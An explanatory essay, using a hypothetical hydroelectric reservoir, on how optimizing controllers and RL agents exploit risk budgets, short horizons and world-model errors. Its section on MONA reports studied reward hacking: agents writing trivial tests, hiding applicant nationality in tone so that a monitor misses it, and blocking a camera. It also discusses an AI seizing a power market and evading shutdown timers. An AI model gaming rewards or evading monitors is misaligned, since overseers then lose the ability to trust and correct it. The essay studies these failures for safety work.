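Agents trained by reinforcement learning meet limits less exactly than solvers do. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. The limit was 15 time steps with a collision per run. A standard algorithm that constrained the expected number of these steps settled at an average of about 15, as an optimizer should, but fewer than 70 percent of its runs stayed within the limit.

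The researchers then used quantile constraints, which are chance constraints in another form. For example, requiring the 90th percentile of cost to be at most 15 is the same as requiring at least 90 percent of runs to stay within 15. Across three tasks, their method kept 89 to 90 percent of runs within the limit when the target was 90 percent, and 93 to 95 percent when it was 95 percent. An earlier quantile method usually exceeded its safety target but got less reward. In the simplest task with a 90 percent target, the earlier method kept 92 percent of runs within the limit and got a reward of 8.6, while the new method kept 89 percent within the limit and got 16.1.

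Li and colleagues count a result closer to the target as better, even when the other result is safer than required, so their algorithm is designed to use up the permitted probability of failure. This leaves little room for error. If the target is 95 percent, a result of 93 percent means a failure rate of 7 percent instead of 5, which is 40 percent more failures than the target allows.

Larger violations appear in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), which tested trained agents for 100 runs each with a cost limit of 25. In the navigation tasks, robots had to avoid hazards. In the locomotion tasks, simulated bodies had to move without exceeding a speed limit. Some of the results were:

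| Task | Algorithm | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (PointGoal1) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 |
| Navigation (PointGoal1) | CPO | 19 | 139 |
| Navigation (PointPush1) | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 |
| Locomotion (HalfCheetah) | SAC-Lagrangian | 308 | 597 |
| Locomotion (Ant) | SAC-Lagrangian | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Locomotion (HalfCheetah) | OQ-SAC | 0 | 0 |

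On PointGoal1, the three algorithms that earned high rewards had average costs of about twice the limit. CPO met the limit on average but made little progress on the task, and its worst runs were far over the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also tried four ways of strengthening the constraint in navigation, but the agents stopped earning rewards before their worst runs came within the limit.

The locomotion results suggest that agents do not always use their whole budget. Several agents performed well at a cost far below 25, apparently because they could move quickly enough without breaking the speed limit. OQ-SAC, the paper's own method, also used a fixed penalty for each unit of cost, so the agent gained by reducing its cost even within the limit. The evidence does not isolate the cause, because the worst runs were safe only in locomotion tasks and most results came from only three training runs.

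How often an agent exceeds its limit is also a poor guide to how far it exceeds it, so *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the two separately. In one task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18 percent of runs and the agent Safe AD in 36 percent. But A-Lag's violations were about twice as large (12 compared with 6), so the average excess over all runs was about the same. A-Lag would therefore do better under a chance constraint, but the two would do about equally well under a limit on the expected excess.

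### When spending the budget is acceptable

People set a risk budget so that a system can use it. Ono and Williams point out that an underwater vehicle must go near the seafloor to observe it in high resolution. They add that an operator might prefer limiting the probability of failure to setting a penalty for it, because it is hard to say what a scientific discovery is worth compared with a lost vehicle. Owners who choose a 5 percent limit intend to allow a plan with a 3.7 percent probability of failure, and if it fails, they bear the loss themselves and lose little more than the vehicle.

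This defence is weaker if the people who set the limit did not expect the system to use all of it. Suppose a regulator approved the 0.1 percent limit when engineers were planning peaks of 94 m. Under the model, replacing the engineers with an optimizer would raise the flood risk a millionfold without any change to the rules. The defence also holds only if the estimated risk is accurate and the failures are similar enough in severity that counting them is a reasonable measure of harm.

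The limit should also reflect how much damage a failure would do. Any limit on the probability of a flood implies a dollar value for avoiding one. At a planned peak of 96.91 m, the last small increase in risk brings in revenue equivalent to about $30 million per expected flood. If a flood would do $300 million of damage, revenue minus expected damage is highest at a planned peak of about 96.2 m, where the chance of a flood is about 1 in 12,000. Operators who can estimate the damage even roughly could subtract the expected damage from the objective and keep the 0.1 percent limit as a backstop.

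## Harm after the verified period and harm that adds up

The reservoir's 0.1 percent limit covers one month, but the dam will operate for decades. A controller that meets the specification every month can still do harm over a longer period. It may earn more this month by leaving a problem for the next, or it may take a small permitted risk so often that a failure becomes likely.

### Selling all the water by day 30

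Suppose a unit of water, 1 m³/s released for a day, earns $1,000 this month and would earn $1,500 next month. The controller's objective counts revenue only up to day 30, so it assigns no value to water left in the reservoir after that. The plan that maximizes this objective draws the reservoir down as far as the turbines and the lower limit allow, and the operator loses $500 on every unit that the controller should have saved.

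Adding a clause to the specification does not prevent the harm if the clause covers the same 30 days. Suppose the clause requires the dam to release at least 50 m³/s every day for the farm and the fish downstream. The plan does this through day 30, but on day 31 the reservoir has no water to spare, so if only 20 m³/s flows in, only 20 m³/s can flow out. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, but effects on day 31 are not relevant to a specification that ends at day 30.

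Hydropower planners have long known about this defect. Costa, Calixto and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary Conditions for Hydrothermal Operation Planning Problems*, call it the "end-of-world" effect. Their planning model works backwards from the last month, T. Leaving aside the averaging over possible inflows, it calculates

V_t(x) = min over u of [c_t(x, u) + β V_{t+1}(x′)], with V_{T+1}(x) = 0.

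Here V_t(x) is the lowest cost of running the system from month t onwards with x units of water in storage. The decision u costs c_t this month and leaves x′ units for the next. The factor β discounts future costs. Setting the final function to zero gives leftover water no value, so the model empties the reservoirs.

### Valuing the water that remains

*An overview on formulations and optimization methods* (Kong, Skjelbred and Fosso, 2020) describes two common repairs for schedules that cover a week or less. The planner can require each reservoir to finish near a target level, sometimes its starting level, or the objective can include a value for each unit of water left at the end. With an end value of $1,500, the reservoir controller would sell a unit this month only for more than that. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes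 storage targets as hard boundaries and water values as soft guidance.

*SHOP* (Aasgård, 2019), which describes a Norwegian scheduling tool, explains that water not released from a large reservoir today may instead be used to generate electricity two years later. The tool plans only one or two weeks ahead, so a model with a longer horizon must supply the value of the stored water.

An end value that is too high causes the opposite problem. *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) values leftover water at the profit it would make if the generator ran at its design speed with no running costs. No real use of the water earns that much, so the best plan always ends with the dam full. A full dam would be dangerous just before the snowmelt.

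Another repair is to plan well beyond the period of interest. Brazil's grid operator, which dispatches about 160 hydroelectric plants, plans five years ahead but adds five years to the model, so that leftover water is treated as worthless only at the end of year ten. Costa and colleagues, some of whom work for the operator, tested whether this is enough by comparing the ten-year model with one that repeats the same year of data forever. In a simplified version with one reservoir, the ten-year model still undervalued water in each of the first five years.

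In a version with four regional reservoirs, they simulated both policies in 10,000 scenarios. Under the ten-year model, the system stored less water, ran fuel-burning plants less in the wet seasons and had to cut off significantly more electricity demand. Storage looked stable around years four to six, so planners with only that model could have concluded that the extension worked.

The endless model assumes that rainfall, demand and equipment follow the same yearly pattern forever. Forecast errors also affect the end value. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) describes how overoptimistic forecasts make the planning model calculate future costs as if more water were coming, so saving water looks less worthwhile.

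### Ending in a state that can stay safe

A water value may not protect the town, even though it protects later revenue. Suppose the snowmelt can raise the reservoir by up to 0.5 m a day for ten days, even with every gate open. If the controller ends day 30 at 96.91 m with the melt about to begin, the level could reach 101.91 m on day 40. A monitor that detects the melt on day 31 can trigger a backup controller, but by then the backup has no safe action left.

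Control engineers prevent this with a terminal constraint, a condition on the state in which a plan ends. The final state must belong to a control-invariant set, a set of safe states from which some permitted action always keeps the system inside the set, whatever disturbance the model allows. Engineers can calculate the largest such set as follows:

1. Start with every state that the specification allows, which here means every level up to 100 m.
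2. Remove each state from which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states on the next day.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

With one day of melt to go, this procedure removes levels above 99.5 m, because the water could still rise by half a metre. With two days to go it removes levels above 99 m, and with all ten, levels above 95 m. Earlier in the year the limit is higher, since the controller still has time to lower the water. The state must therefore include the date as well as the level.

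The terminal constraint makes the controller recursively feasible, so if it has a safe plan today, it will have one tomorrow. Suppose today's plan has 30 daily releases and ends inside the invariant set. Tomorrow the controller can keep the remaining 29 releases and add one that keeps the system inside the set. This new 30-day plan meets the same conditions, and the argument applies again on every later day. If inflows are uncertain, the plan must state what to do for each possible inflow, but the reasoning is the same.

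This turns a 30-day proof into a permanent guarantee, but only if the model always stays correct. Every repetition of the argument uses the same limit on the snowmelt. If one warm spring raises the level by 0.7 m a day, a reservoir that started at the "safe" level of 95 m reaches 102 m. Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests because conditions shift over long periods and because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. The same objection applies to a fixed world model. Engineers can update the model every month, but they may then find that the reservoir is already too full.

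An invariant set also needs a limit on the disturbances. The reservoir's forecast error is normally distributed and therefore has no limit, so no level is certain to remain safe. Engineers would have to accept some probability of failure in every period, and the probability of at least one failure would grow with the number of periods.

### Small risks over many months

If the controller uses its full risk budget of 0.001 every month for ten years, the chance of at least one failure is

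1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.113, or 11.3 percent.

This upper limit holds even if the months are not independent, as long as each month's proof starts from the reservoir's actual state and accounts for everything that has happened so far.

| Monthly probability of failure | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (the specification) | 1.2% | 11.3% | 45% |
| 0.5 percent (if the true standard deviation is 1.2 m) | 5.8% | 45% | 95% |
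| 1 in 120,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Keeping the ten-year risk to 0.1 percent would require a monthly limit of about 1 in 120,000. The highest permitted planned peak would then be about 95.7 m instead of 96.91 m, which would cost the operator about $121,000 a month. Risk also adds up across copies of a system. If a hundred similar dams had the same specification and independent forecast errors, the chance of at least one failure in a single month would be 9.5 percent.

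The chance that the model is wrong can compound in the same way. If the chance of model error (ε) is 0.001 each day, Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ falls from 97 percent over 30 days to 2.6 percent over ten years. To keep the ten-year figure at 90 percent, ε must be about 1 in 35,000, or one day in 95 years. But this is a worst case, in which every day brings a new chance of error. If a model that is right for a month usually remains right, the chance that the guarantee holds is much higher than the bound.

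### Harm that accumulates without bad luck

Small harms can add up to serious damage even if a controller always complies with its specification. Suppose the specification permits the release to rise by 150 m³/s in a day, and each such rise washes 1 cm of soil from the riverbank beneath a road. One rise does no noticeable damage, but 300 of them remove 3 m of the bank and the road collapses.

Harm can also add up across separate approvals. Suppose the river carries 50 m³/s below the dam and the fish need 40. A farm asks to take 2 m³/s, and the verifier approves the request because 48 would remain. If it checks ten such requests separately, each against the full 50 m³/s, it approves them all, and only 30 m³/s remains.

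The repair is to make the running total part of the state. Let z_t be the damage up to day t and d_t the damage done on that day, so that

z_{t+1} = z_t + d_t, with z_t ≤ B on every day.

The specification can then limit total erosion to B, just as it limits the water level. Reservoir models already do this with water. In the water-balance equation that Kong and colleagues give, storage at the end of a period equals storage at the start plus inflow minus outflow. A plan therefore can't release more water in total than the reservoir has, even if each day's release is within its own limit.

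The total must carry over from one verified period to the next, or the controller will start every month with a fresh allowance. A total that resets on a fixed date, such as 1 January, lets the optimizer gain by using up in December whatever allowance remains. A limit on the total over the previous 365 days avoids that deadline. The controller also needs to keep some allowance in reserve, because if it has none left when a flood threatens, it must either exceed the erosion limit or let the reservoir overflow. An invariant set that includes the running total would rule out states that force this choice.

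### Shutdown timers

Despite these problems with short horizons, Dalrymple argues for them in *A list of core AI safety problems* because they weaken an AI system's incentive to gain power. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal, but they often take time to pay off. He proposes giving the system a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button, so that power gained too late to use before the shutdown doesn't help its plan.

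Suppose a controller could spend $2 million of its revenue on taking control of the regional electricity market, which would earn it an extra $10,000 a day. The plan would take 200 days to pay off. An optimizer with no time limit would choose it, but one with a 30-day horizon would reject it because it would lose $1.7 million over that period. If the extra income were $100,000 a day, the plan would pay off in 20 days, so the 30-day horizon would not prevent it.

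A timer could also be hard to evade. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers could prove in the near term, without complex specifications, that AI hardware is time-limited, or "mortal".

However, the time limit removes later harms from the objective along with later benefits. The controller therefore has no incentive to leave water in the reservoir, just as it has no incentive to seize the electricity market. Dalrymple's condition that a plan must leave most people "physically and mentally intact" is in effect a terminal constraint, but a weak one. People could be healthy on the last day and still have an empty reservoir or a contaminated water supply that will harm them the following month. To prevent this, the constraint would have to require a final state from which people can remain safe.

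The objective and the specification can have different horizons. An operator could count revenue for 30 days and require proof of flood safety for 60. This would rule out the plan that floods the town on day 40, and it would not reward slow attempts to gain power. But the longer proof relies on the model for twice as long and only protects against harms that the specification covers. Adding an end value to the objective would cover later losses more broadly, but it can bring back the incentive that the timer was meant to remove. If the end value includes money or control over other systems, gaining them on day 29 becomes worthwhile.

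### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep foresight without that incentive. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies to reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent learns to choose each action for its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximize only

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

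where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current ones. They then tested the method in three settings:

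- Writing tests and code. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made bad code easy to pass. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
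- Loan decisions. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the new text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor almost never noticed. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced this model's score but did not affect the MONA model.
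- Pushing boxes. An agent in a simple grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw this happen. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The researchers also varied the optimization horizon and the quality of the approval in the box task. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the approval was very inaccurate, a one-step horizon was too short for the agent to do the task well, but with an intermediate horizon it performed well without blocking the camera.

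Another experiment shows why the approval must not depend on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten text with the result of a decision by a frozen copy of the model. The agent then learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the text's tone, even though the agent's training was still short-sighted.

The researchers built these environments to include a multi-step hack, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as predicted, but they do not show how often it would prevent harm in a realistic system. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as misleading the overseer about one action. And a model may still pursue long-term plans it learned elsewhere, because MONA removes only the incentive for such plans that reinforcement learning adds.

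A MONA controller for the reservoir would choose each day's release to maximize that day's revenue plus an engineer's rating of the state in which the release leaves the reservoir. The engineer could give a low rating to a nearly empty reservoir, or to a full one before the snowmelt. A water value that engineers set by judgement would fit this approach. One calculated by simulating next month's controller would be closer to the frozen-model experiment, so the controller might learn to exploit flaws in the simulation. The engineer would also need to see the running total of erosion, because someone who assesses each release separately might approve all 300.

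MONA is likely to reduce performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and later proved brilliant, which an overseer would probably not have approved in advance. They judged MONA probably unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, but they expected monitoring to become insufficient as systems grew more capable. They advise making each step the largest unit that overseers can assess accurately. If the dam's engineers can reliably judge a week of releases but not a month, the controller should optimize one week at a time.

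## Policies that exploit errors in the world model

The wrong standard deviation in the earlier examples distorted the predictions for every schedule in the same way, but most models are less accurate for some options than for others. A reservoir model might predict levels well for steady releases and poorly for abrupt ones. An optimizer that compares many schedules will tend to pick one that looks better in the model than it would be in practice.

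### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Let Vᵢ be the estimated value of option i and μᵢ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate c and the option with the highest true value b. Then

E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c].

The chosen option c has the highest estimate, so E[V_c] is at least E[V_b]. Because the estimates are unbiased, E[V_b] equals b's true value, μ_b. No option is truly better than b, so μ_b is at least E[μ_c]. The chosen option is therefore worth no more than its estimate on average, and usually less.

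The forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and 3.24 with a thousand. In a 2007 correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because errors then change the choice less often.

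Selection also distorts estimates of risk. Suppose the reservoir model forecasts revenue correctly but misjudges each schedule's planned peak by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A schedule with a true planned peak of 97.81 m is 0.9 m too high. The verifier accepts it only if the model underestimates the peak by at least three standard deviations, which happens about one time in 740, so if an engineer proposes one such schedule, the verifier will almost certainly reject it. But if a search tries a thousand of them with independent errors, the verifier has a 74 percent chance of accepting at least one. That schedule earns $90,000 more than any that truly complies, so the optimizer picks it. Its real chance of exceeding 100 m is 1.4 percent, 14 times what the specification allows.

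Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods. If the options' true values have variance τ² and the estimates have error variance σ², the corrected estimate lies a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the way from the overall mean to the raw estimate. In the three-option example τ² is zero, so every corrected estimate equals the mean and nobody is disappointed. With the right variances, the correction works for any number of options. An operator could estimate the variances from past schedules, but the search may favor schedules unlike any in the records.

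### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a wrong model could ever be safe from this kind of exploitation. It compares two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Let T be the real one and T′ the world model. J_T(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under T, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

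J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better according to the world model.

The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions, such a pair almost always exists if the policy set is large enough to contain some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones (an open subset). The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in the same order and models that give every policy the same value.

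The proof compares the two models' gradients. A policy's value is a smooth function of its action probabilities, so each model has a gradient, the direction in which value rises fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise its value under one model and lower it under the other. Moving the policy slightly in that direction and slightly in the opposite direction produces a reversed pair. The paper shows that if the gradients instead point the same way throughout the open subset, the models must rank all policies identically.

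Limiting the optimizer to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem, because these sets also contain open subsets. A typical verified set does too, because if any policy meets the specification with slack, sufficiently similar policies also meet it.

The theorem extends a result by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they used the same pair of inequalities with two reward functions instead of two transition models. They found that on the set of all stochastic policies, a reversal is unavoidable unless the reward functions rank policies identically or one of them is constant. Their proof relies on value being linear in the reward, because a policy's value is the sum of each reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because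 a change on day 1 affects which states the policy reaches on every later day, but the gradient argument covers both cases.

Any instance of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking with a suitable reward function, but the reverse is not true. For example, if rewards and policies both ignore the state, errors in the transition model cannot change the ranking of policies, but errors in the reward function can.

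### Finite lists and short horizons

A designer might try to escape the theorem by giving the optimizer a finite list of policies, which helps for reward functions. Skalse and colleagues proved that, except in degenerate cases, every reward function then has a non-constant substitute that ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any pair, for instance by ranking two of them equally.

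*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns the reward in only one. Every possible transition model puts these policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently without a reversal. Even a badly wrong model therefore cannot mislead the optimizer in this example. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee but does not show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite lists.

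A model will rank a finite list of policies correctly if its error in each policy's value is less than half the smallest difference in value between any two policies. That accuracy is realistic for five schedules. But a controller that chooses between two releases on each of 30 days has about a billion possible schedules. If their revenues span $10 million, the average gap between consecutive schedules, ranked by revenue, is about one cent.

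Since small reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines ε-exploitation, which requires the two models to disagree by more than ε in each direction. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event after the same state and action. A reversal larger than ε is then impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than the safe horizon

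H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

This is because a reversal larger than ε in both directions requires the errors in the two policies' values to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one value must be wrong by more than ε. No error can be that large within the safe horizon. The bound is tight, so any longer horizon would be unsafe for some pair of models with the same δ.

A simpler sufficient condition is a horizon shorter than √(ε/δ). By this rule, planning ten times as far ahead requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate.

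Suppose the most the reservoir's dam can earn in a day is 1, and the operator tolerates reversals of up to that amount. An effective horizon of 30 days then requires δ to be at most 1/841, or about 0.12 percentage points. If the true standard deviation of each day's forecast error were 1.2 times the modelled one, δ would be about 0.09 and the safe horizon only 4.4 days. With most models, reversals are smaller than in this worst case. In the paper's two exploitable examples, with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

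### Reversals and harm

A reversed ranking does not necessarily hurt anyone. The theorem guarantees only that some reversed pair exists, and its proof constructs two nearly identical policies. The optimizer might choose neither of them, and both might be safe. Suppose the model ranks a schedule with a planned peak of 94.1 m as better than one with a peak of 94.0 m, but the lower one earns $10 more. An operator who follows the model's ranking loses $10, and the flood risk stays far below the limit.

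*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, counting a case only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic problem. By an analogous standard, the $10 mistake would not count as exploitation if the chosen schedule still outperformed the engineers' usual ones.

A correct ranking does not ensure safety either. If the true standard deviation is 2 m instead of 1 m, the model still ranks all schedules correctly by revenue and by flood risk, but the schedule at 96.91 m has a 6 percent chance of exceeding 100 m. The size of the error matters more for safety than the ranking does, because the verifier compares a probability with a fixed limit.

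### Planners inside learned models

Experiments show that exploiting errors in a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions, can do a lot of damage. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. In each round, a typical planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the closest predicted outcomes and draws the next samples from around them. They executed the plan after every round to see whether more searching helped.

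In a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, running more rounds helped only at first. The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The researchers also compared pairs of candidate plans and measured how much of the predicted difference in cost appeared in the true costs. On average, 85 percent did after 10 rounds, but only 44 percent did after 20. By then the planner was choosing plans mostly because of errors in the model, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

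They traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated changes in position by half, so the search found plans whose actions were too large. With corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82 percent and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell to 5 percent. Ordinary checks had missed the mistake because the faulty model's error on held-out data was normal and its predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance.

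The problem is common but not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven stopped solving 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six stopped solving at most 8 percent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated control task. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step prevented exploitation, an explanation that fits the safe-horizon theorem.

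Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found a similar failure in training. Kieto trained a policy to play a ten-hero battle game entirely inside a learned model and regularly tested it in the real game. In two runs, wins in the real game repeatedly rose to about 30 out of 60 and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measurement taken inside the model tracked these drops. The model undervalued fighting relative to safely gathering experience, so the policy learned to stop fighting.

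The model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on its training games, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. Retraining on the policy's recent games reduced this ratio to 1.16. In a controlled comparison, policies trained in the improved model won 58 percent of real games when playing one of the two sides, compared with 49 percent for policies trained in the old model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the same repair, retraining its model on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories.

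Errors can also mislead people who use a model only to compare policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two learned models overestimated the success of robot policies, especially weak ones, which made good and bad policies look more alike. However, none of the models in these experiments had the proven error bound that advocates of guaranteed safety propose.

### Sound overapproximation

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends such bounds. She argues that a safe model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, it may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. A sound overapproximation contains only true statements of this kind.

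Her argument is logically valid. If the model always allows for the real behavior, whatever the verifier proves about all the allowed behaviors is true of the real one. This holds for every policy, so a search cannot find one that was wrongly accepted. The reservoir's 95.36 m limit, for example, allows for any standard deviation up to 1.5 m, so the controller stays within its permitted risk if the true value is 1.2 m. The model may still overestimate the schedule's revenue, but that costs the operator money without endangering the town.

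A sound bound must cover the option with the largest model error. In the earlier example, where the error in each planned peak had a standard deviation of 0.3 m, a margin of 0.93 m is enough for 99.9 percent confidence about one schedule. The same confidence about all of a thousand schedules requires 1.43 m, and a billion schedules require 2.1 m. The margin grows slowly because extreme values of a normal error are rare, and it would grow much faster with a heavier-tailed distribution.

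In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that people can build such models for the problems that matter most. He maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification as one method among several. He says of guaranteed safe AI that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone must still show that the model matches the world. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound overapproximations are feasible.

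A model that allows anything to happen is sound but not useful, because the verifier can never accept a plan. Bounds can quickly become this loose. Suppose the reservoir model allows an error of 0.2 m a day, always in the same direction. Over 30 days the errors could add up to 6 m, so the verifier would reject any plan that ends the month above 94 m. Over a year they could add up to 73 m, and it would probably reject every plan. Measuring the level and replanning each day keeps the errors from accumulating, but only if the controller can always recover from one day's error.

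Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that one could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a whole body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a conservative test. But it is sound only if biologists can reliably bound every such interaction, and Ammann concedes that a full system of this kind is beyond current capabilities.

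Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, offers an easier version in the comments. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences it judged safe, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Engineers could then model the machine instead of the human body.

Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds agree on more than their tone suggests. Ammann writes that the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. One commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggests assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits and limiting the AI system's output to that length, but admits that nobody knows a good value for N.

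She is right about systems whose behavior engineers can bound from physics or design, but his view holds for systems that depend on how people respond to an AI system's output. The reservoir falls between these cases because conservation of water limits how fast the level can change for a given inflow and release, but the largest possible inflow depends on weather that may have no precedent in the records. Whether the reservoir model is sound is therefore an empirical judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, the optimizer can exploit the error.

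### Monitoring the model's assumptions

Ammann's safeguard is a runtime monitor that switches to a backup controller when the model's predictions fail. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but monitoring is still useful because it can test some of the assumptions about the world that the proof depends on and the verifier cannot check.

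The protection this gives depends on how quickly evidence arrives. Suppose the reservoir's monitor tests the size of each month's forecast error, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the true standard deviation is 2 m instead of 1 m, about seven months of data give an 80 percent chance of detecting the error. If it is 1.2 m, reaching the same chance takes about 90 months, during which the flood risk is five times the permitted level. Daily forecasts would supply evidence faster, but errors confined to rare floods would remain hard to detect.

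A monitor also needs data from the real system. Kieto could see the collapse only in real games, where kills and deaths closely tracked wins. Tian and colleagues found no score that reliably identified a failing plan before they executed it. But they raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent, without retraining the model, by penalizing plans whose actions did not match the movements it predicted. The penalty makes the model's errors harder to exploit but does not prove that a plan will work.

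A monitor may detect an error only after the controller has acted, so the system must still be recoverable at that point. Ammann describes black-box simplex, a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler baseline controller. The verifier checks that the next few steps keep the system in a region from which the baseline can return it to safety. If they might not, the baseline takes over before those steps are taken. The check needs accurate predictions only a short time ahead, but the recoverable region, like the reservoir's invariant set, is only as reliable as the model used to compute it.

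## Effects through variables the world model leaves out

Better estimates and tighter error bounds help only with quantities that the world model contains. They do nothing for omitted variables, which the policy affects but the model does not contain, such as the oxygen in the river below the dam:

schedule of releases → oxygen in the river → dead fish

The model includes only the schedule, so a runtime monitor has no oxygen prediction to check. All the fish could die even if every water level forecast were correct.

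### When an omitted variable raises the objective

Dead fish earn the operator nothing, so this harm is an incidental side effect. Other omitted variables also affect the objective. Suppose the specification limits the daily rise in the release to 150 m³/s only when a warden reports campers downstream, and the model treats the number of campers as independent of the schedule. In reality, people stop coming if the river is often cold, muddy and unpredictable. The limit then applies on fewer days, and the operator earns more:

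schedule → campers' willingness to visit → days when the limit applies → revenue

In the earlier example, the limit cost $50,000 in a week of high prices. A controller that emptied the campsite before eight such weeks would earn $400,000 more without violating any clause.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a simple test for this difference, using a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences. The graph allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action through that variable to its objective. The path through the campers reaches revenue, but the path through oxygen ends with the fish, so the graph allows an incentive to control the campers but not the oxygen.

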